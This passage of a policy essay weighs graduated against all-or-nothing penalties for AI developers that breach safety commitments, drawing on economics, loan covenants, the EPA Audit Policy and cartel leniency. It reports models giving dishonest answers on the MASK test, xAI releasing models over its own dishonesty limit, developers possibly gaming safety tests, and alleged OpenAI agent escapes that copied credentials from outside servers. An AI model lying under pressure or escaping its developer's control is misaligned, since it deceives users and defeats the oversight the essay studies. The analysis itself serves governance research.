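The choice also depends on how harm grows with severity. If half of all developers are like A and half like B, average severity is 0.6 under the $80 million step at 0.2 and 0.67 under the $80 million line, so the step is slightly better if harm is proportional to severity. But if harm grows with the square of severity, so that a breach twice as severe does four times the damage, average harm is 0.52 under the step and 0.45 under the line. The step does worse here because its failures are concentrated in the most severe breaches, which counts heavily against it for a technology whose worst outcomes are catastrophic.

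Both designs need a large enough penalty to work. If the straight-line penalty rose only to the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, it would stop A at x = 0.995.

### What the regulator has to know

To set the step well, the regulator needs a fair idea of b(x), which is private information. It also needs to know how likely the developer thinks it is to get caught. The $80 million step at 0.2 keeps A at 0.2 as long as A puts that chance above 40%. If A privately puts it at 35%, the expected penalty is only $28 million, so A abandons the commitment entirely and nets $22 million. Under the straight line, the same belief moves A only from 0.6 to 0.72, so misjudging A's belief matters much less.

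This sensitivity can also help the regulator. B ignores the step when the detection probability is 0.5, but it would stop just short of 0.2 if the probability rose slightly above 0.6. The same increase under the straight line would only move B from 0.73 to about 0.67. Outside auditors, like those Illinois will require from 2028, could therefore make an all-or-nothing penalty far more effective, provided it is already close to working.

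A regulator will face several developers with very different gains from breaching, and those gains will change whenever a rival releases a better model. A step in the penalty that was large enough in January may be too small by June, and the regulator gets no warning before a developer jumps from a minor breach to a total one. The regulator gets more warning under a graduated schedule because breaches worsen gradually.

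### When nobody can measure a breach exactly

The example so far assumes that everyone can measure x precisely. In practice, an auditor has to judge how much worse it is to skip a test than to run it badly, and two auditors may disagree.

Suppose the penalty again jumps by $80 million at a severity of 0.2, but the auditor's readings are normally distributed around the true severity with a standard deviation of 0.02. If A stays just under the threshold, it now has an almost even chance of a reading above it, so it backs away to about x = 0.16. The measurement error creates some marginal deterrence because each step towards the threshold raises the chance of the penalty.

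A modest increase in measurement error, to a standard deviation of 0.05, leads A to ignore the commitment instead of being over-cautious. A would have to retreat to about 0.12 to be reasonably safe, and could then expect to keep only $9 million, whereas it can keep $10 million by ignoring the commitment.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee described this pattern in a 1986 article on uncertain legal standards. Uncertainty gives a company a reason to take extra care, because more care lowers its chance of liability. But it also lets some offenders escape and punishes some companies that complied, which makes care less worthwhile. Companies tend to be too cautious when there is a little uncertainty and not cautious enough when there is a lot. The straight-line penalty avoids this problem in the example because, as long as the auditor's errors average out to zero, the expected penalty is still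 40x and A still stops at 0.6.

AI commitments can be uncertain in wording as well as in measurement. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also act on its own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release. When companies can argue about where a line is, the uncertainty can easily be larger than the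 0.05 that was enough to lose Developer A.

### The case for rare and ruinous penalties

An all-or-nothing penalty can be the better design even when measurements are noisy. In the 1970s the economist James Mirrlees showed that under some conditions the best response to noisy evidence is a severe penalty that almost never applies.

His argument relies on higher audit readings being stronger evidence of a breach. Suppose an auditor examines every developer, and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. A fully compliant developer gets a reading above 0.3 about once in 740 examinations, while a developer with a true severity of 0.1 gets one about once in 44, or 17 times as often. For readings above 0.5, the figures are once in 3.5 million and once in 32,000, so the developer in breach is 110 times as likely to get one. A regulator can therefore attach a very severe penalty to extreme readings,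 knowing that compliant developers will almost never suffer it.

An all-or-nothing penalty must be very large to deter a small breach. A breach of 0.1 is worth $9.5 million to Developer A. Cancelling that gain takes a penalty of about $440 million if the line is at 0.3, and about $300 billion if it is at 0.5. The larger penalty is 50 times the EU's maximum fine for a company with $200 billion in revenue. The regulator would also have to know exactly how often extreme measurement errors occur, and no regulator will ever see enough model releases to check an estimate of one in 3.5 million.

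Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a different objection in 1987. Mirrlees's offender makes one choice and waits for the result, whereas theirs acts repeatedly and adjusts to how things are going. Suppose a developer is banned from releasing new models for a year if it leaves its monitoring off for more than 30 days in a calendar year. If it has missed two days by the end of November, it can leave monitoring off for most of December without triggering the ban. If it reached 31 days in June, it has no reason to turn monitoring on again before the new year. A fixed charge for each day avoids both problems, since another day adds the same amount whatever has happened before.

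Holmström and Milgrom proved that, in their model, the best incentive scheme is linear. The proof relies on special assumptions, including an agent whose attitude to risk doesn't change as it gets richer, so it doesn't establish that linear schemes are best for AI developers. But the intuition still applies to them. The more chances a company has to check its position and respond, the more easily it can game a threshold. AI developers have many such chances, because they can test a model, adjust it and test it again before anyone outside sees a result.

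### Companies that stop just short of the line

If an all-or-nothing penalty works as the model predicts, companies should cluster just short of the threshold that triggers it. Researchers call this bunching, and the best evidence for it comes from bank loans.

A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower must meet, such as a limit on its debts relative to its earnings. A borrower that breaks the covenant is in default even if it has made every payment, and the lender gains the right to demand its money back. The "debt covenant hypothesis" holds that managers take deliberate steps to avoid breaking covenants.

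Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested whether borrowers deliberately avoid breaching loan covenants. They used Dealscan, a database of private loan agreements that records the actual covenant terms, to measure each borrower's slack, the distance between its financial ratio and the limit in its contract. If borrowers deliberately avoid breaches, there should be more of them just inside the limit and fewer just outside than a smooth distribution of slack would predict. Dichev and Skinner found clear support for the hypothesis.

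Their result has mostly held up. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study with different ways of calculating slack, different tests for a break in the chart and different bar widths. The result was sensitive to bar width but generally held, including when they extended the data to cover 2000 to 2019. It did not hold for the most common financial covenant, which limits debt relative to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). They suggest that borrowers' incentives and ability to avoid default vary by covenant.

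Bunching just inside the limit is also far from universal. From 1996 to 2008, between 4% and 9% of US public companies were in breach of a covenant in any given quarter, and nearly 40% were in breach at some point. Many of them presumably tried to stay inside the limit and couldn't.

When many companies report debt ratios just inside a covenant's limit, some may have cut their debt, as the lender wanted, while others may have only changed their accounting. The ratios alone don't show which happened. The same ambiguity would arise with AI models, since a developer whose model narrowly fails a safety test could make the model safer or find a version of the test that it passes.

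AI safety frameworks contain many thresholds that companies could cluster around. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every framework METR had studied by August 2024 used capability thresholds. Most are too vague to produce a chart like the one for loans, but they can still put pressure on companies. Holden Karnofsky has described how Anthropic's old framework pushed the company towards finding that its models lacked dangerous abilities. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a more precise limit in 2025, a rare case of a numerical one.

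### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

The limit used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester records the model's answer in a situation that rewards a false statement, then asks about the same facts in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

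In a framework dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a clear limit for deploying a system, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway.

| Date of model card | Model | Dishonest answers on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
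| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified version of the test |

xAI's explanation for the 71.9% was that it had built the model for coding and didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The same card concedes that people can use it as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher argues that the excuse points the wrong way, because a coding agent acts on its own more than a chatbot does, so losing control of it is arguably the greater risk.

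Grok 4 Fast has had less attention, but it was a second release over the limit. Users can run it with or without step-by-step reasoning, and without reasoning it lied on 63% of questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that an added instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, the latter still over the limit. It is unclear whether users got the benefit, because one passage of the card describes the instruction as a measure xAI had implemented and another states that the deployed version didn't include it.

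Grok 4.1 then scored 49% and 46%, both worse than Grok 4's 43%, although xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing how often the model lies.

Six scores from one company are far too few to show bunching just under the 50% limit, and ordinary differences between models could easily produce them. Four of the six, all from 2025, fall between 43% and 49%, and the model of the developer's choice would predict some drift towards the limit, since nothing below it discourages dishonesty. But nothing in the cards shows that xAI adjusted Grok 4.1, which scored 49%, or its test, to get under the limit.

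The score is also imprecise. With 1,000 questions, a rate of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the model's true rate on questions of this kind were exactly 50%, a fresh set of 1,000 would still give 49% or less roughly one time in four. xAI kept its promise as written, because the promise was about the score, but the score is only weak evidence that Grok 4.1's true rate was below 50%. The 71.9% and 63% results are many standard errors over the limit, so chance can't explain them.

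xAI could argue in two ways that the 71.9% release was not a breach. First, its framework allowed that, for some kinds of release, the benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The model card didn't invoke that clause, although it made a similar argument about coding. Second, an early version may have been available before the limit was published, since xAI's launch announcement said it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic". Neither argument is very convincing. If the exception covers any release the company thinks worthwhile, the limit restricts very little, and the full launch still came after the framework.

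The case shows that a precise public limit won't necessarily stop a company from releasing a model far beyond it. The framework attached no penalty to exceeding the limit, so the case can't show whether an all-or-nothing penalty would have stopped xAI. Because xAI published all of these scores itself, the case is at least as much about disclosure without consequences as about deterrence.

It also doesn't prove that the releases were dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that's right, a large overshoot on the test could cause little harm, and a severe penalty would have punished the wrong thing, however clear the limit was.

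xAI kept the limit for a while. xAI (2025) repeated it word for word in a new framework at the end of December 2025, written to comply with SB 53. From January, when that law took effect, a release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have cost the company up to $1 million. The next score in the table is much better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts the fall to 27% down to the model possibly following instructions better, but the company had also modified the test, so part of the change may come from that.

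In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the numerical limit with "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company, renamed SpaceXAI after it became part of SpaceX, also changed how it scores the test. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% on MASK-Rectified, a version that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. That may well be a fairer test, since a model playing a villain isn't deceiving anyone. But the 1.9% isn't comparable with the 49% or the 71.9%, and the framework no longer sets a numerical limit to judge it against.

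If xAI had faced a graduated fine that started at zero at 50% and rose with each percentage point above it, the 71.9% score would have cost it much more than the 54% that Grok 4 Fast could have reached with its honesty instruction. xAI would then have had a reason to add that instruction even though it wasn't enough to get under the limit. Under a single fixed penalty, improving from 63% to 54% would not have reduced the fine. A graduated fine would also have made the difference between 49% and 51% matter less, so there would have been less reason to nudge a score under the limit or argue over one or two points that the test can't reliably measure.

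### Harm that jumps

The best argument for a penalty that jumps at a threshold is that some harms also jump at a threshold. If a regulator could set the expected penalty equal to the harm at every level of breach, a developer would go further only when its own gain exceeded the additional harm. The penalty should therefore rise gradually where the harm does and jump where the harm jumps.

A promise to keep a dangerous model's weights private is the clearest example of a commitment that can't be broken in a small way. A company that offers the model only through its own website can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, and the company can't recall the copies.

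A step penalty also avoids several of its usual weaknesses here. An auditor doesn't need to estimate how severe the breach is, because the weights are either public or not. Detection is almost certain, so the penalty doesn't have to be raised to make up for offenders who go undetected. And a developer that stops just short of releasing them has done what the public wants.

The argument for an all-or-nothing penalty is weaker for theft, though stolen weights are just as hard to recall. A developer controls only how well it guards the weights, and the chance of a theft rises gradually as security gets worse. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm and each missing safeguard raises its chance by one percentage point, each lapse adds $100 million of expected harm. A fixed penalty for falling below some security standard would give a developer already below it no reason to fix one lapse unless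 it could fix enough to meet the standard. A graduated penalty therefore suits security lapses better, even though the disaster they can lead to is all-or-nothing.

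## Which design gets developers to report their own breaches

Neither graduated nor all-or-nothing penalties deter a breach that the developer expects to keep secret. Whether the developer reports the breach depends on how the consequences of reporting it compare with those of keeping quiet.

### When confessing is the cheaper choice

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked through this comparison in a 1994 article. Suppose a developer has already committed a breach. If someone catches it, it pays F, which is simply p(x) for a breach of that severity. If it reports the breach first, it pays r for certain. Silence costs q × F on average, so a developer that cares only about money reports when

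r < q·F.

Suppose the chance q that an unreported breach is discovered is 0.2, and the penalty F is 100. A developer that stays silent then faces an expected penalty of 20. If a reported breach also carries the full penalty of 100, reporting is five times worse than silence, so the developer keeps quiet. If the penalty for a reported breach is 19, the developer reports.

This discount reduces deterrence only slightly. A developer considering a breach expects to pay 20 without the discount and 19 if it plans to report and receive the discount, so the only extra breaches are those worth between 19 and 20 to the developer. In return, developers that reason this way report every breach, and the regulator can use its investigators on other developers. Kaplow and Shavell also pointed out that a company that dislikes risk would rather pay a certain 19 than face a one-in-five chance of paying 100.

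| Penalty for a reported breach | Does the developer report? | Average cost of a breach to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no discount) | No | 20 |
| 50 | No | 20 |
| 19 | Yes | 19 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 |
| 0 | Yes | 0 |

Even a reduced penalty of 50 for reported breaches brings in no reports, because it is still more than the expected penalty of 20 for not reporting. The discount has to be larger than 1 − q, which is 80% here and would be 95% if only one breach in 20 came to light. Once r is below 20, cutting it further brings in no more reports and only makes breaches more rewarding. If the reported penalty is 5, a developer that gains 12 from skipping a test can skip it, report the breach and still be 7 ahead.

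A regulator can't set the discount precisely, because whether a developer reports depends on its own guess about q. If the penalty for a reported breach is 19, a developer that puts its chance of getting caught at 10% stays silent. One that puts it at 40% reports, but its expected penalty for a breach falls from 40 to 19. Any single discount will therefore be too small for some developers and too generous for others. A slightly too generous discount is usually safer. In the example, a penalty of 21 gets no report, while a penalty of 15 gets the report but reduces deterrence by a quarter.

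Money isn't the only motive, of course. Anthropic has published its own failures to follow its framework, with no discount on offer.

### The discount matters more than the shape

Neither graduated nor all-or-nothing penalties will get developers to report their own breaches unless reporting lowers the penalty. Without such a discount, a developer that reports a breach of severity x faces a penalty of p(x). If it stays silent, its expected penalty is q × p(x), where q is the chance of being caught, and this is lower whenever q is below 1.

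A regulator can also encourage self-reporting with an all-or-nothing penalty, by charging 100 for any serious breach it discovers and 19 for any that a developer reports. But all-or-nothing penalties are appealing partly because nobody can bargain over them, and a discount invites bargaining. Some severe penalties, such as withdrawing a licence, are also harder to reduce than a fine.

Graduated penalties have a clearer advantage for small breaches. If penalties start only at x = 0.5, a breach of 0.2 carries no penalty, so the developer gains nothing by reporting it. Under a linear schedule, the same breach carries a penalty of 20, and the developer's expected penalty if it stays silent is 4, so it would report the breach if the penalty for doing so were below 4. Such reports could warn a regulator early, for example that a company has started switching off its monitoring at weekends. Reporting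 also takes staff time and may bring bad press. If those burdens are equivalent to a penalty of 3, the penalty for a reported breach has to be below 1, so the sensible penalty for a minor breach that the developer reports is probably zero.

Penalties that rise with repetition can discourage the first confession. Suppose the penalty for a second breach doubles to 200, and the developer sees an even chance of committing one. If the penalty for confessing to the first breach is 19, confessing also adds 10 to the developer's expected later penalty, for a total of 29. Silence carries an expected penalty of 20 now and adds only 2 later, because an unconfessed breach counts against the developer only if someone discovers it. Since silence totals 22, the developer confesses only if r, the penalty for confessing, is below 12.

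The New York and Illinois laws could discourage developers from reporting a breach, since the maximum fine triples after a first violation. A legislature could avoid this by not counting a promptly reported breach as an earlier violation, at least the first time.

### Getting the damage repaired

A report also lets somebody fix the problem. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, pointed out that firms that don't report their violations clean up only when the authorities catch them. Suppose a flaw would cost $5 million to fix and would do $50 million of harm if left unfixed. With a detection probability of 0.2, four out of five companies that don't report the flaw never fix it, so the average cost to society is $41 million, made up of $40 million in harm and $1 million in repairs. If the company reports the flaw and repairs it, the cost is $5 million.

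This argument applies only partly to AI developers. A developer has its own reasons to fix a hole in its test environment and can do so without telling anyone, but it can't quietly repair damage to other people's systems. If its agents have copied passwords from another company's servers, the other company needs to know so that it can change them. The benefit of early repair is another reason to set r generously when a breach affects outsiders.

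### Companies that would rather not know

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders already know what they have done, but an AI developer may have to run expensive tests or read millions of agent actions to learn whether it has broken a commitment.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that avoid looking for their own violations. Their example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which paid for a review of its emissions and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state's health department used Coors' own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never have known about otherwise. Other companies could easily conclude that they shouldn't do such reviews.

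A uniform fine can discourage companies from investigating themselves, because an investigation leaves evidence that makes detection more likely. In a numerical example, Pfaff and Sanchirico put the chance of detection at 30% for a company that has investigated itself and 15% for one that hasn't. With a fine of 100, a company that looks for a problem and leaves it unfixed expects to pay 30, while a company that never looks expects to pay 15. Fining the second company 200 instead would make the expected fines equal and remove the incentive to avoid looking.

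A regulator rarely knows how hard a company has looked for its own violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging by things it can see. One is whether the company disclosed the violation, since it can't disclose what it hasn't found. Another is whether the company left a problem unfixed that it would have fixed had it known. They would increase the penalty for such unfixed problems, which reverses the usual practice of punishing companies more for what they knew.

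The third clue is how the violation came to light. In their example, 70% of the investigating companies that get caught are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20% of the others. The fine should then be one and a third times the harm if such a document turns up and eight times the harm if it doesn't, which gives both kinds of company the same expected fine. (The paper prints the first figure as one third, but its arithmetic works only with one and a third.)

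For an AI developer, the revealing document might be a log of what its agents did. A regulator following this advice would impose a smaller penalty for a breach recorded in the developer's own logs and a much larger one for a breach that a victim had to point out. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days into the incident.

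California's SB 53 does little about this problem. Its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never face a deadline. Failing to monitor is itself a breach only if the developer chose to promise monitoring in its framework.

### What happened when the EPA offered a discount

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a self-reporting discount since 1995, under what it calls its Audit Policy. The agency's fines have one part that recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules and another, the "gravity" part, that reflects how serious the violation was. The discount applies to the gravity part. The original terms, as Pfaff and Sanchirico set them out, were:

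- A company pays no gravity fine if it found the violation through a systematic auditing programme, disclosed it within 10 days (later 21), corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated with the agency.
- It pays a quarter of the gravity fine if it met all the other conditions but found the violation some other way.
- It gets no discount if the violation is part of a repeated pattern, or has caused or may cause serious harm.
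- It gets no discount if it came forward only after the government or a private plaintiff had prompted it.

Under the 1 − q rule, a 75% discount persuades a company to report only if the company thinks its chance of getting caught is above 25%. The full discount avoids that problem, and recovering the money the company saved stops it from profiting by breaking the rules and then confessing. An AI regulator could likewise recover the revenue from an early launch, if it could work out how much that was.

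The exclusion of serious harm would be harder to copy. A violation that causes a disaster is almost certain to be detected, so a discount for reporting it is mostly unnecessary. But the exclusion also covers violations that could have caused serious harm but didn't, which outsiders seldom notice. An AI regulator would probably want to hear about these near misses more than almost anything else.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined inspections, violations and pollution at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to find out whether those that disclosed went on to behave better. Facilities that reported themselves and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also moved enforcement resources away from them, and the results suggest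 this was justified.

The working-paper version, Toffel and Short (2008), was less encouraging. It measured performance by one-time toxic releases, such as leaks and spills, which regular auditing should help to prevent. These declined on average at facilities that had reported themselves, but the decline was clear only at those that already had clean records. There was no evidence of it at facilities with a history of violations. Companies also chose whether to report, so those already planning to clean up may have been more likely to do so. This suggests that one confession from an AI developer with a poor record is a weak reason to inspect it less.

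Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, also found that hazardous waste facilities that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected afterwards. But facilities with poor records gained more than those with good ones, the reverse of what Toffel and Short's working paper found for air pollution. Stafford thought companies might be disclosing strategically to keep inspectors away. Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose than rarely inspected ones, as the r < q·F rule predicts.

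Companies can also report selectively. Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that a firm might confess to small violations to distract the agency from large ones. When they examined real disclosures in 2004, more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies may have been hiding worse violations, but paperwork errors are also common and easy to find, and the policy excluded the most serious violations. An AI regulator should expect many reports about late documents and few about dangerous models, and it shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of honesty.

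The regulator also needs to keep investigating. Self-reporting saves money because fewer cases need detective work, but Pfaff and Sanchirico note that the regulator must stay ready to carry out its threat. If the regulator in the example cut its inspections until q fell to 0.1, developers would no longer report breaches when the penalty for a reported breach is 19.

### The first to confess goes free

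The US Department of Justice offers an all-or-nothing reward for confessing to membership in a cartel, a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Since 1993, it has automatically granted immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses before an investigation has begun, if the company meets certain conditions. A company that confesses second can still bargain for a lighter sentence, but it can't get immunity. The policy has produced many confessions. Applications soon rose from about one a year under an older, discretionary policy to more than one a month.

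More confessions could mean that the leniency policy was exposing more cartels or that there were more cartels to expose. In a 2009 article, the economist Nathan Miller separated these explanations by looking at timing. If leniency improves detection and then deters new cartels, discoveries should jump when the policy starts and later fall below their old level. Miller found this pattern in two decades of US cartel cases. He estimated that leniency raised the rate at which authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. Both figures depend on his model, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. US penalties for price-fixing were also becoming harsher over the same period.

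Immunity works here partly because it makes the members of a cartel fear each other. If the authorities would catch a company 20% of the time, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that a partner will confess, its chance of punishment is 44%. The EPA's discount lowers r, whereas cartel leniency lowers r to zero for one company and raises q for every member.

Most breaches of AI commitments have only one offender. If a developer acting alone could always get full immunity by confessing, it could breach its commitments without penalty, as in the last row of the table. A cartel member can't count on immunity because a partner may confess first, and even the member that gets immunity still faces lawsuits from its customers.

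An AI regulator could create a similar race by ending the discount as soon as anyone else reports the breach. The developer would then have to report before its employees, its outside evaluators and any company its models had harmed. The EPA already does something a little like this by refusing to reward companies that needed prompting to report.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had published only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the published number as 28. By either count, about two thirds were not public.

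The unpublished incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI did not have to publish every one. California's main complaint about them is that OpenAI has withheld the details. The state's Attorney General alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI's public response has focused on future measures. AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026) reports that the company says it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why it left so many incidents unpublished.

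The suit could easily discourage disclosure. A number OpenAI gave investigators became one of the most quoted facts in the case against it. The state wants the same penalty for each violation whether or not OpenAI had published the incident behind it. A lawyer at a rival company might now advise the company to define "loss of control" narrowly, write fewer internal reports and tell investigators as little as possible. The Coors case would support the same advice.

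There is also a good argument that the suit will encourage disclosure. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing an investigation, and a company that had published all 80 incidents would be harder to accuse of either. The suit also shows that a state can learn about incidents a developer has kept secret. If other developers conclude that q is higher than they had thought, staying silent will look riskier to them.

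The first effect is probably stronger at the moment. Developers can see how an admission hurt OpenAI, but they have no example of a company that published everything and was treated more leniently. That could change if a court or a settlement punished the unpublished incidents much more heavily than the published ones, because other developers would then have something close to a self-reporting discount to rely on.

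Attorney General Rob Bonta might also be able to adopt a policy like the EPA's without a new law, because that policy is only a guideline for how the agency's staff use their discretion. For example, he could promise not to seek penalties for incidents that a developer publishes within 15 days and repairs. The promise would not bind Florida or private groups, which have their own suits against OpenAI.

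Companies had the same worry about other plaintiffs when the EPA's policy began. Pfaff and Sanchirico count 21 states that had passed some form of "audit privilege", which keeps the results of a company's self-audit out of court. An equivalent for AI would make developers more willing to investigate themselves, but it could also stop victims from using the best evidence of what happened to them.

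A wider legal duty to report might bring in more incidents even without a discount. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) ran an experiment in which participants carried out a production task and had accidents that some were required to report and others could report voluntarily. Dishonesty was common, but people reported accidents more often when they had to, which suggests that many dislike lying more than leaving something out. A company's legal department may be more willing to lie than the participants were. Still, the Hugging Face attack apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, so staying silent about it would not have required lying to the state.

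### Raising the chance of getting caught

A higher q improves both deterrence and reporting. Suppose an outside review has a 30% chance of exposing a particular breach, an employee has a 20% chance of reporting it and a victim or researcher has a 20% chance of finding it. If these chances are independent, q, the chance that at least one of them exposes the breach, is about 0.55. The developer would then report the breach if the penalty for a reported breach were below 55, so the regulator could nearly triple that penalty, from 19 to 54. The discount needed to encourage reporting would shrink from just over 80% to about 45%.

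In an outside compliance review, an independent party checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews by 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* gives several reasons to expect reviews to find breaches. Reviewers can notice lapses the company missed, and employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. People also tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming.

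How much a review raises q depends on what the reviewers see and whom they tell. The paper compares a minimal version with a comprehensive one:

| | Minimal review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm and technical experts |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Internal reports, staff interviews, codebases and monitoring systems |
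| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company isn't complying | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimal review would hardly change q. Charts and policies show what a company intends, and a regulator that learns only that a review took place can't punish anything. The comprehensive review could raise q a great deal, but it costs more and exposes more secrets. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It also warns that employees may censor themselves when they know a reviewer will read what they write, which is the same problem as the avoided paper trail.

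Even a thorough auditor can miss deliberate deception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, their near-term goal for leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and a broader view of the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. For now, audits raise q more for careless companies than for dishonest ones.

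Evaluators inside a company can catch problems that an annual review would miss, because they see tests as they happen. OpenAI's four evaluators could do this if they have access to experimental models and can report their findings without the company's permission. If OpenAI controls what they publish, they will mainly help it discover its own breaches, and OpenAI will still decide whether to report them.

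Whistleblowers already have the access they need, but they need protection. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act's protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices that somebody has disabled a safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law is poorly suited to AI companies because many dangerous decisions there break no law.

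### A safe harbour for people who look

A safe harbour is a law or company promise that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Without one, a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may violate the developer's terms of use, and could lose access or be sued for finding problems the public needs to know about.

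Their proposal protects the people who examine a developer, and only if they follow established best practices. It does not reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own breaches. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which harm occurs and nobody is responsible for it. For example, the safe harbour should not protect an auditor who carelessly leaks a model's weights.

This kind of safe harbour raises q but does not change r. A legislature that adopted it without a self-reporting discount would catch more breaches, but a developer that discovered its own breach would still be better off financially staying silent and hoping nobody else noticed.

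## Whether a severe penalty will be carried out

After someone establishes a breach, a regulator, court or government still has to decide to impose the penalty, and it may conclude that the drawbacks of doing so are too great. The examples so far assumed that a penalty always follows an established breach.

Suppose a regulator can punish a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue either by banning all its sales for three months, which would cost it about $5 billion in sales, or by fining it $300 million. The regulator has an 80% chance of establishing the breach in either case. If it does, the company believes there is only a 2.5% chance that it would go through with the ban, but a 75% chance that it would go through with the fine.

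| Penalty | Size | Chance of establishing the breach | Chance the regulator then acts | Overall chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month ban | $5 billion | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | $100 million |
| Fine | $300 million | 80% | 75% | 60% | $180 million |

The ban is almost 17 times larger than the fine but deters less. An overall chance of 4% would be enough to reverse this, since the ban's expected cost would then be $200 million. Deterrence depends on what the company believes, so a regulator's firm intention to impose the ban does not deter a company that doubts it.

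After a breach, a regulator that can choose whether to impose a penalty will do so only if the benefits, such as ending a danger or discouraging later breaches, outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits grow with the severity of the breach. A company might well believe that a government would shut it down after one of its models helped to kill people, but not for filing a safety report a month late.

### The case for the harshest credible threat

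Much of the theory of credible threats comes from research on cartels, whose members can't ask a court to enforce their agreement. AI developers that sign a voluntary accord are in a similar position.

Suppose two developers agree to run expensive safety tests every quarter. If both run the tests, each earns 3. If one skips them, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both skip them, each earns 1. In a single quarter, each does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so the agreement fails.

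If the two expect to meet again every quarter, each can threaten to respond to a breach. Under a grim trigger, a single breach ends cooperation for good. A company that skips the tests gains 2 this quarter (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later quarter (1 instead of 3). Let δ be the value today of earning 1 next quarter. The later losses are then worth 2δ/(1 − δ), and the company keeps testing if

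2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.5. Most companies value next quarter's income at far more than half of this quarter's, so the threat easily works.

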